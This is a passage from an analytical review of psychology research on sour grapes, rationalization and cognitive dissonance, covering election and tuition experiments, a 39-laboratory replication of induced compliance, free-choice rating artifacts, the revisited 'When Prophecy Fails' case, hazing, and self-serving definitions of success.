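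In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, researchers approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read a made-up expert forecast, which ranged from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. They then rated how desirable each presidency would be on a 9-point scale. Republicans rated Bush lower when he seemed likely to lose, and rated Gore higher when he seemed likely to win. Democrats also rated Gore lower when he seemed likely to lose, and showed a weaker tendency to rate Bush higher when he seemed likely to win. Ratings by people who supported neither party did not reliably follow the forecasts.

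These shifts were small compared with the effect of party loyalty. Based on the test statistics Kay and colleagues report, party accounted for about 16 times as much of the variation in ratings of Bush as the forecasts did. Republicans who expected Gore to win viewed him more favorably, but they still much preferred Bush.

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the election study. A forecast of the vote also shows people what others think, and some participants handed their answers directly to the experimenters, so they might have been saving face. A second study therefore used anonymous questionnaires about a decision by university officials. The researchers told 203 Stanford students that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. A large cut seemed less desirable to students who thought it unlikely, and a large increase seemed less undesirable to those who thought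 it likely. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect.

Two earlier studies fit the idea that people rationalize only when something is at stake. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Tom Pyszczynski in which people found a lottery prize less attractive if they thought they were unlikely to win it, but only if the prize was large. They also describe a study in which William and Claire McGuire asked people to list good and bad consequences of events such as a rise in ticket prices for major sports events, and found no sign of rationalization. Kay and colleagues suggest that students didn't care enough about ticket prices, which is plausible, but they came up with this explanation after the fact. Their fees study is better evidence that the stakes matter, because they varied the size of the change themselves.

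This finding is hard to reconcile with the exception that Sjåstad and colleagues found. Partisans, who cared most about the election, adjusted most, but ambitious people, who presumably cared most about the test, adjusted least. One difference is that a test-taker can try harder, whereas a voter at an airport can do almost nothing about the result. People who care more about a goal may try harder while they can still affect the outcome and adjust more once they can't, but neither study tested this.

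### Not foreseeing one's own recovery

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) argues that people generally don't know how readily they adapt. When they predict their feelings, they overlook the same "psychological immune system" that Quilty-Dunn invoked to explain rationalization. In six studies of events such as the end of a romance, an election defeat, rejection by an employer and an academic's failure to get a permanent post, participants overestimated how long they would feel bad. They also predicted equally lasting distress whether or not their defences were likely to help.

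Studies usually find that people overestimate how strongly they will react to future events, but Sjåstad and colleagues' participants underestimated how happy success would make them. Both mistakes could arise because people don't notice that they talk themselves out of minding a failure. Before failing, they don't foresee that they will do this, so they expect too much pain. Afterwards, they don't recognise their indifference as a defence, so they expect too little pleasure from success.

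Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspect that part of the overestimate comes from the way researchers ask. Someone asked to predict how she will feel after an election may take this to mean how she will feel about the election. Afterwards, the researchers ask how she feels in general, when she also has other things on her mind. In their studies of an election and an exam grade, Levine and colleagues asked people to predict and report both their feelings about the event and their feelings in general. Their criticism applies less to the practice-test experiments, where everyone answered the same questions. A confusing question should have affected both groups alike, so it wouldn't explain why only the people with bad feedback gave low forecasts. It could still affect the claim about how far those people underestimated their happiness.

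### When a ban makes something more attractive

According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people want to keep their freedoms and will value an option more if someone takes it away. In one of his experiments, participants who were to receive a record as a gift learned that they could not choose a certain one, and then rated it as much more desirable. This is the opposite of sour grapes, in which people value an option less because they cannot have it.

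Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, asked when people behave like Aesop's fox and when they behave like Brehm's participants. They noticed that research on rationalization mostly dealt with things that had happened or definitely would, whereas people in reactance experiments could usually get around the restriction. Brehm's participants, for example, could buy the record in a shop. Laurin and her colleagues therefore predicted that people would rationalize a restriction that was sure to take effect and resist one that might not.

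They first asked 76 students about lower speed limits in cities. Some read that a new law would definitely take effect, some that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would, and some read nothing about a law. Students who thought the law was certain favoured lower limits more than this last group did, and students who thought it was only likely favoured them less, though the second difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .06). Both effects were clearer among students who drove a lot, and neither appeared among those who seldom drove.

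The students may simply have drawn conclusions about the law from what they read. A law that is certain to pass may seem like a good law, while the mention of a vote suggests that some people object to it. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving, and told half of them that the ban was planned for India. The clues about whether it was a good law were the same for both countries, but only people who expected the ban in their own country changed their ratings. They thought phone use less important if the ban was certain and more important if it was not, even when the chance of officials voting it down was "quite small".

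The comparison with India is a clever way to separate wishes from information, but both experiments were small. The students were divided into three groups of about 25, and the Americans into eight groups of about 32. With so few people in each group, chance could have produced much of the neat pattern, and larger replications would be more convincing.

Certainty also can't be the whole explanation, because Kay and colleagues' outcomes were never certain. Students told that a large fee increase was 80% likely could still hope to avoid it. By Laurin and colleagues' rule, they should have become more hostile to the increase, but they became less hostile. People who did badly on the practice test could also still hope for a top score, and most of them devalued it anyway. It may matter whether someone is taking away a freedom. A ban on phones restricts what drivers may do, whereas nobody had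 forbidden the test-takers to do well. If this difference matters, the runner would devalue the goal of 3:30 if she were too slow for it, but would resist if the organizers announced that they might stop admitting runners of her age. No experiment described here varied certainty separately from whether a freedom was being taken away.

In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin later used three field studies to test whether people would rationalize an expected change more once it took effect. San Franciscans rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles, people in Ontario rationalized a smoking ban, and Americans rationalized Donald Trump's presidency. They did so more in the days just after each change than just before it (abstract reprinted by MindBlog, 2018). People already knew the changes were coming, so knowledge alone doesn't explain the increase. But the changes weren't randomly assigned,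 and other things that changed in those days, including news coverage and people's own experience of the new rules, may have contributed.

### Forecasts made within minutes

Apart from the field studies, most of this evidence comes from ratings people made minutes after hearing some news. Random assignment makes it good evidence that the news changed the ratings. It is weaker evidence about goals like the runner's, which take months of training, because participants had little invested in tasks such as guessing the weight of a whale. The experiment on academic performance is closer to her case.

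The ratings also don't show whether anybody gave up. Scientific American suggests that people who underestimate the pleasure of success may not fully commit to another attempt, so the forecast would harm them even if they still valued the goal. But detachment can be useful if the goal really is out of reach and the person moves on to a better one, as Sjåstad also told Folkestad. To find out which happens, researchers would have to record what people do after failing, such as whether they practise, pay for another attempt or leave. They would also have to ask what people now count as success, since someone can still value a top score but change their definition of one. Other experiments have examined this kind of change.

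The most informative step in the practice-test experiments was giving everyone a top score, which was possible only because the goal had never been out of reach. Most people who have given up on something never find out whether they would still enjoy it. The experiments also left only a few minutes between failing and succeeding, whereas long-term studies can follow people for years after they give up. A runner who says for ten years that times don't matter may come to mean it, and a time of 3:29 might then please her no more than she predicted.

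## Experiments on attitudes after an act or a choice, and their replications

In the practice-test experiments, people reacted to news about their chances. In the best-known dissonance experiments, they react to something they have just done. In induced-compliance experiments they argue against their own opinion, and in free-choice experiments they choose one thing and give up another. Both designs have faced serious challenges since 2010. The free-choice findings have held up better, although the change they show may be less like the fox's than psychologists used to think.

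### Lying for a dollar

In an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959, students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards an interviewer asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had lied for $1 gave an average rating of 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those who had lied for $20 and −0.45 for those who had not lied.

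Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20, a lot of money at the time, was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the students paid $1 relieved the conflict by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting. If rewards simply made people more favorable to whatever they had said, the $20 group should have changed their opinions more. But each group had only 20 students, and the researchers had discarded the data of 11 others, all from the groups that were supposed to lie.

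Critics found other explanations for the effect of money, and later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead. According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a guide from a group that promotes reproducible research, these debates also led to the narrower version of the theory, in which dissonance depends on free choice.

Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper's 1983 experiment is typical of this later design. They recruited 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus and divided them into three groups of 10. One group wrote arguments for the ban after hearing that they were free to refuse. Another was told to write the same kind of essay, and the third freely wrote against the ban. The students who had freely argued for the ban moved toward it more than the others did, with a d of 2.40, which is far larger than most effects in psychology. With a difference that large, a student from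 that group would have moved further toward the ban than one from the other groups about 96 times in 100.

### Thirty-nine laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), by David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and many colleagues, describes the largest dissonance experiment so far. The team recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Reviewers approved the design and main analyses before data collection began, so the team could not change them afterwards to get a better result.

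In most of the laboratories, students rated their agreement with a rise in tuition fees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), at least a week before the session. At the session, they read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase, had enough arguments against it and now wanted arguments in favour. The experimenter told some students to start writing these. Others were told that the choice to write was entirely theirs, agreed aloud and signed a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for future committees. Everyone had up to five minutes for the task, then rated the fee increase again.

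| What the students wrote | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, free to refuse | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics, free to refuse | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

(The last column covers only students who gave both ratings, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the other two.)

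Giving students a choice made no difference. The d between the two groups who argued for the policy was −0.03, slightly opposite to the predicted direction. Its 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to include the true value in 95 out of 100 such studies, ran from −0.10 to 0.04, and even the top of that range is a trivial effect. The students had noticed the difference in treatment, since those who were free to refuse rated their freedom at 6.50 out of 9 and those who were instructed to argue for the policy rated theirs at 4.44.

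Students who freely argued for higher fees did end up slightly more favourable to them than students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26). They still strongly opposed higher fees, and nearly half of their one-point change also appeared in the group that wrote about other topics, so without that group it would have been easy to overstate the essay's effect.

Vaidis and colleagues also kept in their main analysis students who refused to write or who wrote against the policy. Earlier researchers usually dropped them. The students who hate a policy most are the most likely to refuse and the hardest to persuade, so dropping them makes the remaining group seem more persuadable. This problem is worse in the free-choice group, because refusing is easier when the experimenter has just said that it's allowed. In the replication, 11% of that group broke the instructions, compared with 6% of the students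 who had no such reminder. When the team repeated the analysis without the students who broke the instructions, choice still made no difference.

### Why arguing might change a mind

Sleegers says in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, an Association for Psychological Science news article about the results, that the effect of writing the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. In Festinger's original version of the theory, inconsistency was enough to cause dissonance.

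But the students may have persuaded themselves. Someone who spends five minutes looking for reasons to raise fees may think of a fairly good one, such as smaller classes, and become slightly less hostile. This requires no discomfort or wish to seem consistent. Comparing these students with those who wrote on other topics can't separate the two explanations, because the latter weren't looking for reasons to raise fees. Telling some students that their arguments will go to the committee, and others that they are only a writing exercise, could help distinguish them. Dissonance theorists would expect more change when the essay might raise fees, but students should be able to persuade themselves equally well in either case.

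The team points out that students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote on other topics, which neither self-persuasion nor Bem's self-perception theory requires. But writing against one's own view could be unpleasant without the discomfort changing anyone's mind. Among students who freely argued for the policy, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to it, and a statistical test did not support the idea that discomfort led to the change. These results aren't conclusive either, because the students reported their feelings after rating the policy. Those who had changed their minds may already have felt better, and the most determined opponents may have found the essay hardest to write.

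### The critics and the reply

Several psychologists wrote commentaries on the replication, and ten members of the team answered them. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) reports an objection by Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones that the instructed students didn't feel especially unfree. Their average rating of how free they felt, 4.44, is close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier studies. If they felt free enough to experience dissonance, both groups would have changed their minds, as they did.

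Sleegers and colleagues reply that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had reported even more freedom, and researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They add that theorists have never agreed on how freedom and attitude change are related. If attitudes change steadily as freedom increases, a gap of two points on the scale should have produced at least some difference between the groups. If people need only pass a certain threshold of freedom, both groups might have been above it, but researchers would then have to specify the threshold before the next experiment.

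*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), a commentary by Pauer and colleagues, reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling instead of what the experimenter had said. Students who argued for the policy moved toward it only if they reported a lot of freedom. Dissonance theorists would expect this, but the reanalysis loses the advantage of random assignment. As Sleegers and colleagues point out, a student who detests higher fees may both feel trapped by the task and refuse to change their mind. They also note that the relationship was reversed among students who wrote on other topics, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

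Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also objected to details of the study. They suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, and that a short unrelated task at the start might have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that a student who blamed a face mask for her discomfort should not have changed her mind, yet writing the essay did change students' attitudes. They add that if a few minutes of another activity can remove the effect of choice, the effect would hardly ever occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something. I find the second reply stronger as an argument about the effect's importance, though the effect might still exist under ideal conditions.

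In their reply, Sleegers and colleagues also collected 104 earlier studies that used the essay task and varied choice. The average group had about 17 people, and nobody had registered a plan in advance. They calculated that a study would need 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology, and none of the 104 studies had that many.

Small studies can miss real effects, and they can also exaggerate them. With 10 people in each of two groups, a difference is usually statistically significant only if d is at least 0.94. If journals mostly print significant results, the small studies they publish will therefore report large effects even when the true effect is slight or absent. Earlier meta-analyses put the average induced-compliance effect at 0.81 and 0.51, but pooling studies does little to correct this bias if the unsuccessful ones were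 never published. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one design.

### Choices and noisy ratings

Jack Brehm published the first free-choice experiment in 1956. Women rated household products such as a toaster, chose one of two to take home, and then rated all the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. Psychologists call this widening gap the spread of alternatives. The spread combines sweet lemons (liking the chosen toaster more) with sour grapes (liking the rejected radio less), so it can't be used on its own to tell how much of each there was.

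In 2010 the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed that ratings can spread even if nobody's liking changes. Ratings are imprecise, and choices contain information about what people really like. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for the toaster and 4 for the radio, but on the day she rates both of them 5. The experimenter sees a tie and offers her a choice between them. She takes the toaster, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, the errors of the first rating are unlikely to repeat themselves exactly, so her ratings drift toward the truth. If they reach 6 and 4, the spread is

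(6 − 5) + (5 − 4) = 2

and it looks as if choosing the toaster made her like it more.

She might also choose wrongly, in which case the same arithmetic gives −2. If people in her position choose the item they truly prefer with probability p, the average spread is

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

This is 1.2 points if they choose correctly 80% of the time. It is zero only if they choose correctly half the time, meaning that their choices are unrelated to their tastes. Picking pairs with tied ratings makes the problem worse, because if someone doesn't like two items equally, a tie in their ratings is itself a result of error.

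Chen had raised a similar objection to an experiment in which Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom gave monkeys a choice between sweets of different colours. A monkey that chose a red sweet over a blue one later tended to prefer green to blue, as if rejecting blue had made the monkey like it less. But slight preferences that the monkey already had could produce the same result. If it likes red more than blue, its full order must be red–blue–green, red–green–blue or green–red–blue. Green ranks above blue in two of the three, so if all orders were equally common to begin with, we should expect the monkey to choose green two times in three even if its preferences never changed.

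Researchers can measure this artifact by having some people rate the items twice before they choose. Their choice can't have affected either rating, yet Chen and Risen found that the ratings spread anyway. Researchers can then subtract this group's spread from that of people who chose after the first rating but before the second. If the spreads were 1.2 and 1.5 points, for example, choosing would account for only 0.3 points. The subtraction may slightly underestimate the effect of choosing, because people who choose straight after their second rating are likely to pick the item they just rated higher, particularly if their tastes vary from day to day, and this increases the spread in the comparison group.

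Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies, with 2,191 participants in total, that had used designs meant to remove the artifact, and still found an average effect of about d = 0.4. The objection to the method was therefore right, but the artifact does not explain the whole effect. However, the studies averaged only about 51 participants each, and the induced-compliance effect also looked solid in meta-analyses until a replication in 39 laboratories cast doubt on it. A replication of similar size would be more convincing than the pooled result.

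### Before or after the decision

A more demanding test by Alós-Ferrer and Granic used lotteries for real money. They made each participant's initial choice of lottery effectively random, without deceiving anyone, and registered their plan in advance. If the mere act of choosing makes people like something more, participants should have favoured the lotteries they had chosen before, but in a large online sample they did not.

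This does not necessarily contradict the meta-analysis. A lottery has stated odds and prizes, so participants have little to reinterpret, much as Kunda would predict. A toaster offers more scope, since someone can decide that the size of the slots matters to her. It's also possible that a choice changes preferences only when people have to think hard about it, which they don't need to do if the outcome is effectively random.

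Some evidence suggests that people's ratings change because of the thinking they do while choosing. In 2019 Katharina Voigt and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements while they made hard choices between items they had rated about equally. Brain activity during the decision and the time spent looking at each item both predicted how the ratings would later change. The changes seemed to begin while people were still choosing, before they had a decision to justify. Douglas Lee and Jean Daunizeau proposed in 2020 that when options seem close in value, people examine them more carefully until they are confident enough to decide. In their experiment with foods, the size of the change in ratings was related to how certain people had been of their first ratings and how confident they were in their choices, as this account predicts.

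Neither study rules out further rationalization after the decision, and people may look longer at something because they have already begun to prefer it. But if values mostly shift during the choice, we may learn little about sour grapes from a free-choice experiment. A runner who can't decide between a city marathon and a coastal one might remember while deciding that the coast is windy, and so rate the coastal race lower. She would have done this even if she could still enter both. To show sour grapes, a researcher would need to find that she lowered her rating after the coastal race became unavailable, without learning or remembering anything new about it.

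### The flood that did not come

Festinger also studied people with much more at stake than students. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them first. No saucers came, and early on the 21st she announced a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had done little to attract converts now began recruiting eagerly, because each new believer would make their own belief easier to keep.

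Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that most of this is wrong, and that the researchers knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. In April, Martin's messages had told her to spread the news. In August, Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her main followers, sent a warning to editors. *When Prophecy Fails* says nobody printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*.

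The papers also show that the observers helped to cause what they observed. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed the group to admit it, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his own supposed doubts. Laughead answered that he had given up just about everything and could not let himself doubt. His answer describes dissonance well, but he was also trying to comfort somebody important who seemed to be losing his faith. Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts were gone. Another observer had joined by inventing a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, which Martin took as confirmation.

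The group broke up soon afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick anyone up physically. She went on channelling messages for decades, and Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Some of Kelly's evidence is less decisive. Several of the notes on recruiting date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive once, so Festinger could have counted them as a reaction to failure. The letters and messages from the spring and summer do not have this problem. Silence in later writings is also weak evidence that someone gave up a belief, and Kelly found no formal recantation by Laughead or his wife. All three went on believing in contact with aliens.

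Kelly rightly counts the later statements as retreats from the prophecy, but they also reinterpret it. Laughead told the same magazine, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." He kept the claim of a rescue but changed what would count as one, just as the runner keeps 3:30 and changes the clock. Martin went further and revised her account of what she had expected. The case no longer supports the idea that failure makes believers recruit harder, but it does include people redefining success after a failure. It can't show how common that is, because it covers only one group, which the observers had influenced.

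Studies of other groups mostly fit Kelly's account better than Festinger's. Kelly describes a Pentecostal group that did not turn to recruiting after its predicted catastrophe failed to happen, a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and research that found Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less successfully after failed predictions. Two influential reviews had concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures. Kelly argues that the reviews relied too much on groups that were still around to study, and that two of the five groups listed as survivors in one review had collapsed immediately.

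### Hazing and conscription

Dissonance theory also predicts that people will value a group more if joining it was unpleasant. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who had to read embarrassing sexual material aloud to join a discussion group rated a very dull discussion more favourably than women who had an easier initiation. This would be a case of sweet lemons, and people have often used it to explain hazing, the painful or humiliating treatment of new members by fraternities, armies and other groups.

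In *Are Hazing Rituals Fungible?*, Cimino and Thomas (2026) write that there is very little rigorous and direct evidence for the common theories that hazing increases solidarity, establishes dominance over newcomers or selects the committed ones. Their paper tests how members design ordeals rather than what effects the ordeals have. But in an earlier study, they followed six sets of newcomers through one American fraternity's months-long induction and found little sign that harsher hazing made newcomers feel closer to the group. They questioned the newcomers repeatedly during the induction, so they didn't have to rely on what members remembered years later. However, they studied only one fraternity, and the hazing wasn't assigned at random.

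Keating, Pomerantz and colleagues, in *Going to College and Unpacking Hazing*, are more favourable to the idea that initiations help groups. They asked 269 undergraduates in sports teams and Greek-letter organizations about their own initiations, and argue that such practices teach relevant skills and attitudes, reinforce status and make members depend on each other. None of these effects requires anyone to justify past suffering. A survey of members also leaves out anyone the initiation drove away, so the remaining members could be more devoted on average because those people have left.

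Conscription seems to offer a cleaner test, since governments sometimes decide by lottery who has to serve. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the 39-laboratory replication, draws on studies of conscription as well as work on hazing and prophecy. It concludes that people who are coerced into taking part in something, or who put effort into it, do not come to justify it as induced compliance predicts, either in democracies or under authoritarian governments. In a well-known study of the 1969 American draft lottery, Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found that young men whose birthdays drew low numbers, which exposed them to service in Vietnam, became more opposed to the war than men with safe numbers, and more likely to vote Democratic.

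The men with low draft numbers did not come to see the war more favorably. But conscription is an awkward test of induced compliance, because conscripts have no choice. Theorists who think that dissonance requires freedom would not expect conscripts to talk themselves into supporting a war, since being forced to serve is reason enough for serving. The results count more heavily against the broader claim that any conflict between what people do and what they believe will shift their beliefs. Even against that claim the evidence is limited, because a low number only put a man at risk of serving, and many who drew one never served. Volunteers who found military service much worse than they had expected would be a better test of the narrower theory, but because they choose to enlist, researchers cannot compare them with others as cleanly as a lottery allows.

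## Experiments on redefining what counts as success

Charles Laughead kept the word for his goal but changed its meaning when he talked of lifted spirits, and the runner does the same when she counts her moving time. An experimenter who asks only how much people like a toaster or a fee increase would miss this kind of change. Psychologists have mostly studied it using phrases like "good leader" and "well qualified", which people can honestly understand in several ways.

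### Nearly everyone above average

In 1976–77 the College Board, an American organization that runs university entrance tests, asked a million high-school students to compare themselves with their peers. In leadership ability, 70% put themselves above average and 2% below. In getting along with others, nobody claimed to be below average, 60% put themselves in the top 10%, and 25% in the top 1%.

*Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, 2012; first published in 1989) cites this survey and argues that people can rate themselves so highly because most words for abilities are vague. For example, one student might get along with others by organizing parties and another by calming arguments, and each can think their own skill is the one that matters.

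They found that people flattered themselves on traits that could describe many kinds of behaviour. On traits like punctuality, where it is fairly clear what counts, people showed no discernible bias, according to a summary in *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995). Vague and clear traits may differ in other ways, so the 1989 team also varied how many criteria people could use for a trait. People with more criteria to choose from were more likely to say that the trait described them. In a further study, some people listed their own criteria before rating themselves, which made no difference, while those who had to use someone else's list rated themselves lower.

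Some of this may be honest. Dunning and colleagues point out that if professors define good teaching differently, most of them can be above average, each by their own definition. Suppose a skill has n unrelated criteria and everyone judges themselves accurately, but by the criterion on which they do best. The share of people who then land in the top fraction q is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If all students are ranked on one criterion, half of them are above the median. If each student instead uses the best of three unrelated criteria, about 88% are. It takes nine criteria to put 60% of students in the top tenth for getting along with others, and 29 to put 25% in the top hundredth. It is hard to think of 29 unrelated ways of getting along with people, and if the criteria overlap, it takes even more. Many of the students must therefore also have overrated themselves on whatever criterion they used, unless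 they didn't take "top 1%" literally.

Even an honest private definition causes problems when people use it to compare themselves with others. If the runner judges herself by moving time and a rival by the official clock, she will think she is faster than she is. Dunning has argued that self-serving definitions become harmful in such comparisons, and experiments by him and others have often found people judging others this way.

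### Easy tasks and clear standards

Besides vagueness, the ease of a task can make people rate themselves highly. People tend to think they are above average at driving and cycling, but below average at juggling and computer programming. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, report the same pattern in experiments, where people mistakenly believed they were better than others on easy tasks and worse on difficult ones. Someone who simply wanted to feel superior would claim to be good at the difficult tasks too. The pattern could arise without that wish, because people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. A student who finds a quiz easy may not fully allow for others finding it easy too.

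*Is overconfidence a motivated bias?* (Logg, Haran and Moore, 2018) tested whether motivation makes people overrate themselves. It distinguished loose claims to be "better than average" from overplacement, which means believing that one ranks higher than one does. Motivation inflated the loose claims, but the effect shrank or disappeared when the researchers clarified the definition of the trait or the standard for assessing it. They concluded that earlier research may have exaggerated the role of motivation by relying on vague traits and measures.

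That is a fair criticism of the idea that people are deluded about their rank. It is a weaker criticism of the idea that people reinterpret goals, because someone can exploit a vague word to look good without being wrong about any particular fact, as with the runner, who knows her official time.

A clear standard doesn't always make people realistic, however. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* describes a study of chess players, who overestimated their ability even though they had official ratings and knew what the ratings meant. A player can accept the rating as the right measure but believe that hers doesn't yet reflect how well she plays. Like Phaedrus's fox, she has then changed a belief rather than her standard.

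### Failing a puzzle and describing a good marriage

These studies show that people choose flattering definitions, but they don't show that failure causes this. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman tested whether it does by threatening students' opinions of themselves.

In their first experiment, 32 Cornell students expected to watch or take part in a role play. Half believed they would play a therapist in front of the others. While waiting, everyone read about Beth, a successful therapist who was tall, the youngest child in her family and a good student, among other things. They rated how much each of six characteristics had helped her succeed, and then said which they had themselves.

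In the second experiment, 24 students took a word test that supposedly measured a fixed intellectual ability. The experimenter said that tests like it would soon be part of the entrance exams for law, medical and graduate schools, which all of the students were at least considering. Some got easy questions and were told they were in the top 15%, while others got hard questions and were told they were in the bottom 30%. During a break, the students filled in a questionnaire as a favour to a graduate student. It described a person who had stayed married for 25 years, and they rated how far characteristics such as being religious or having a distant father had contributed.

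The third experiment used the same test with 20 students, who had described their own personalities a week or two earlier. Afterwards they rated strangers on qualities such as leadership and creativity. The researchers had described one stranger using traits the student claimed to have, and another using traits the student denied having.

| Experiment | Group | Rating of own characteristics | Rating of other characteristics | Difference |
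|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | About to perform | 0.39 | −0.08 | 0.47 |
| Therapist | About to watch | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Marriage | Failed the test | 0.43 | −0.24 | 0.67 |
| Marriage | Passed the test | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.11 |
| Strangers | Failed the test | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| Strangers | Passed the test | 4.5 | 4.6 | −0.1 |

(The first two experiments use standardized scores, in which 0 is the average for each characteristic. The third uses a 7-point scale, and its ratings are of strangers who had those characteristics.)

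In each experiment, only the threatened group favoured people like themselves. The third experiment also rules out two other explanations. Students had written their self-descriptions beforehand, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit what they had just praised. The similar strangers weren't just more likeable either, because students who rated strangers based on someone else's self-description showed no such preference.

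The statistical evidence is much weaker than this neat pattern suggests. Each experiment's conclusion depends on whether the difference in the last column is larger for the threatened group. The test statistics imply a d of between 0.8 and 0.95 for that comparison, but with so few students, only an effect of about that size could have reached statistical significance. The F statistic was 4.37 for the marriage result, where significance required 4.35, and 4.42 for the result about strangers, where it required 4.41. The researchers excluded three students from the marriage experiment because they seemed suspicious, and including even one of them could have strengthened the result or made it non-significant.

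Dunning and colleagues also report that they had planned to test more students after this first batch, but stopped when they found that the effects were already significant. They took this as a sign of how strong the effects were. But stopping when a result is significant, and continuing otherwise, makes a false positive more likely. The experiments need repeating with many more people and a sample size fixed in advance.

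The experiment also differs from the runner's case because the students failed a word test and then changed their views about marriage, which they had not failed at. This resembles Steele's self-affirmation, in which people repair their self-image wherever they can. The runner would be doing the same if, after missing her 3:30 target, she decided that patient people like her make the best parents.

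The standard for a successful marriage also stayed fixed at staying married for 25 years. The students changed only their opinion of what helps people do that. The belief that patience helps people run fast marathons is a theory about how to reach a goal, while counting only the time spent moving changes what reaching it means. Dunning and colleagues treat both as definitions of success. People may be equally flexible about both, but an experiment on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

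### Using what one knows best

People could also define success by their own strengths without wishing to flatter themselves. Dunning and colleagues give the example of drivers in Boston and drivers in the countryside. Each group learns the skills that its roads require and assumes that these are what make a good driver. A city driver may value quick reactions in traffic because city driving is the only kind she knows.

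Much of the evidence fits this explanation just as well. In five studies, *Idiosyncratic trait definitions* (McElwee and Dunning, 1995) found that people who rated themselves differently on a trait also associated it with different behaviour. Those who called themselves dominant tended to emphasize the desirable side of dominance. This could be self-serving, but they may also have seen more of what dominance achieves. Kunda had found that students attributed success at professional school to characteristics they had themselves only if they planned to go there. But students with such plans may be better students, which would make it reasonable for them to use themselves as a model.

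Because students were randomly assigned to pass or fail the word test, those who failed knew as much about marriage, on average, as those who passed. If the difference between the groups is real, knowledge alone can't explain it. The therapist experiment is less decisive, because someone about to play a therapist will naturally imagine herself in the role, and her own characteristics may come to mind for that reason. The experiments also lacked a group that neither passed nor failed, so failing may have made students more self-serving, or passing may have made them less so.

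One result from 1989 suggests that how people rate themselves depends on what they know about themselves as well as on a wish to look good. When people had more criteria to choose from, they were readier to apply negative traits to themselves as well as positive ones. They seem to have searched their memories for anything that fitted the word, and more memories fitted a vaguer word. A wish to look good should, on its own, have led them to use the extra criteria to reject the negative traits.

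Dunning and colleagues suggest studying people with a low opinion of themselves, to find out whether people are trying to feel as good as possible or only to preserve their existing view of themselves. These people should define success in a way that flatters them, as others do, if they want to feel as good as possible, but in a way that excludes them if they only want to preserve their existing view. The second result would also count against the idea that people simply define success by what they know best, since these people still know their own characteristics best.

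### Choosing criteria to suit a candidate

People can also change a standard to favor someone else. In three experiments in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess men and women for jobs that people associate with one sex, such as police chief. Suppose one applicant is tough but communicates poorly, and the other communicates well but isn't tough. An evaluator who wants to hire the man can say that a police chief needs toughness if he is the tough one, and communication skills if he is the good communicator. This changes what "best qualified" means without changing the evaluator's opinion of each applicant's strengths.

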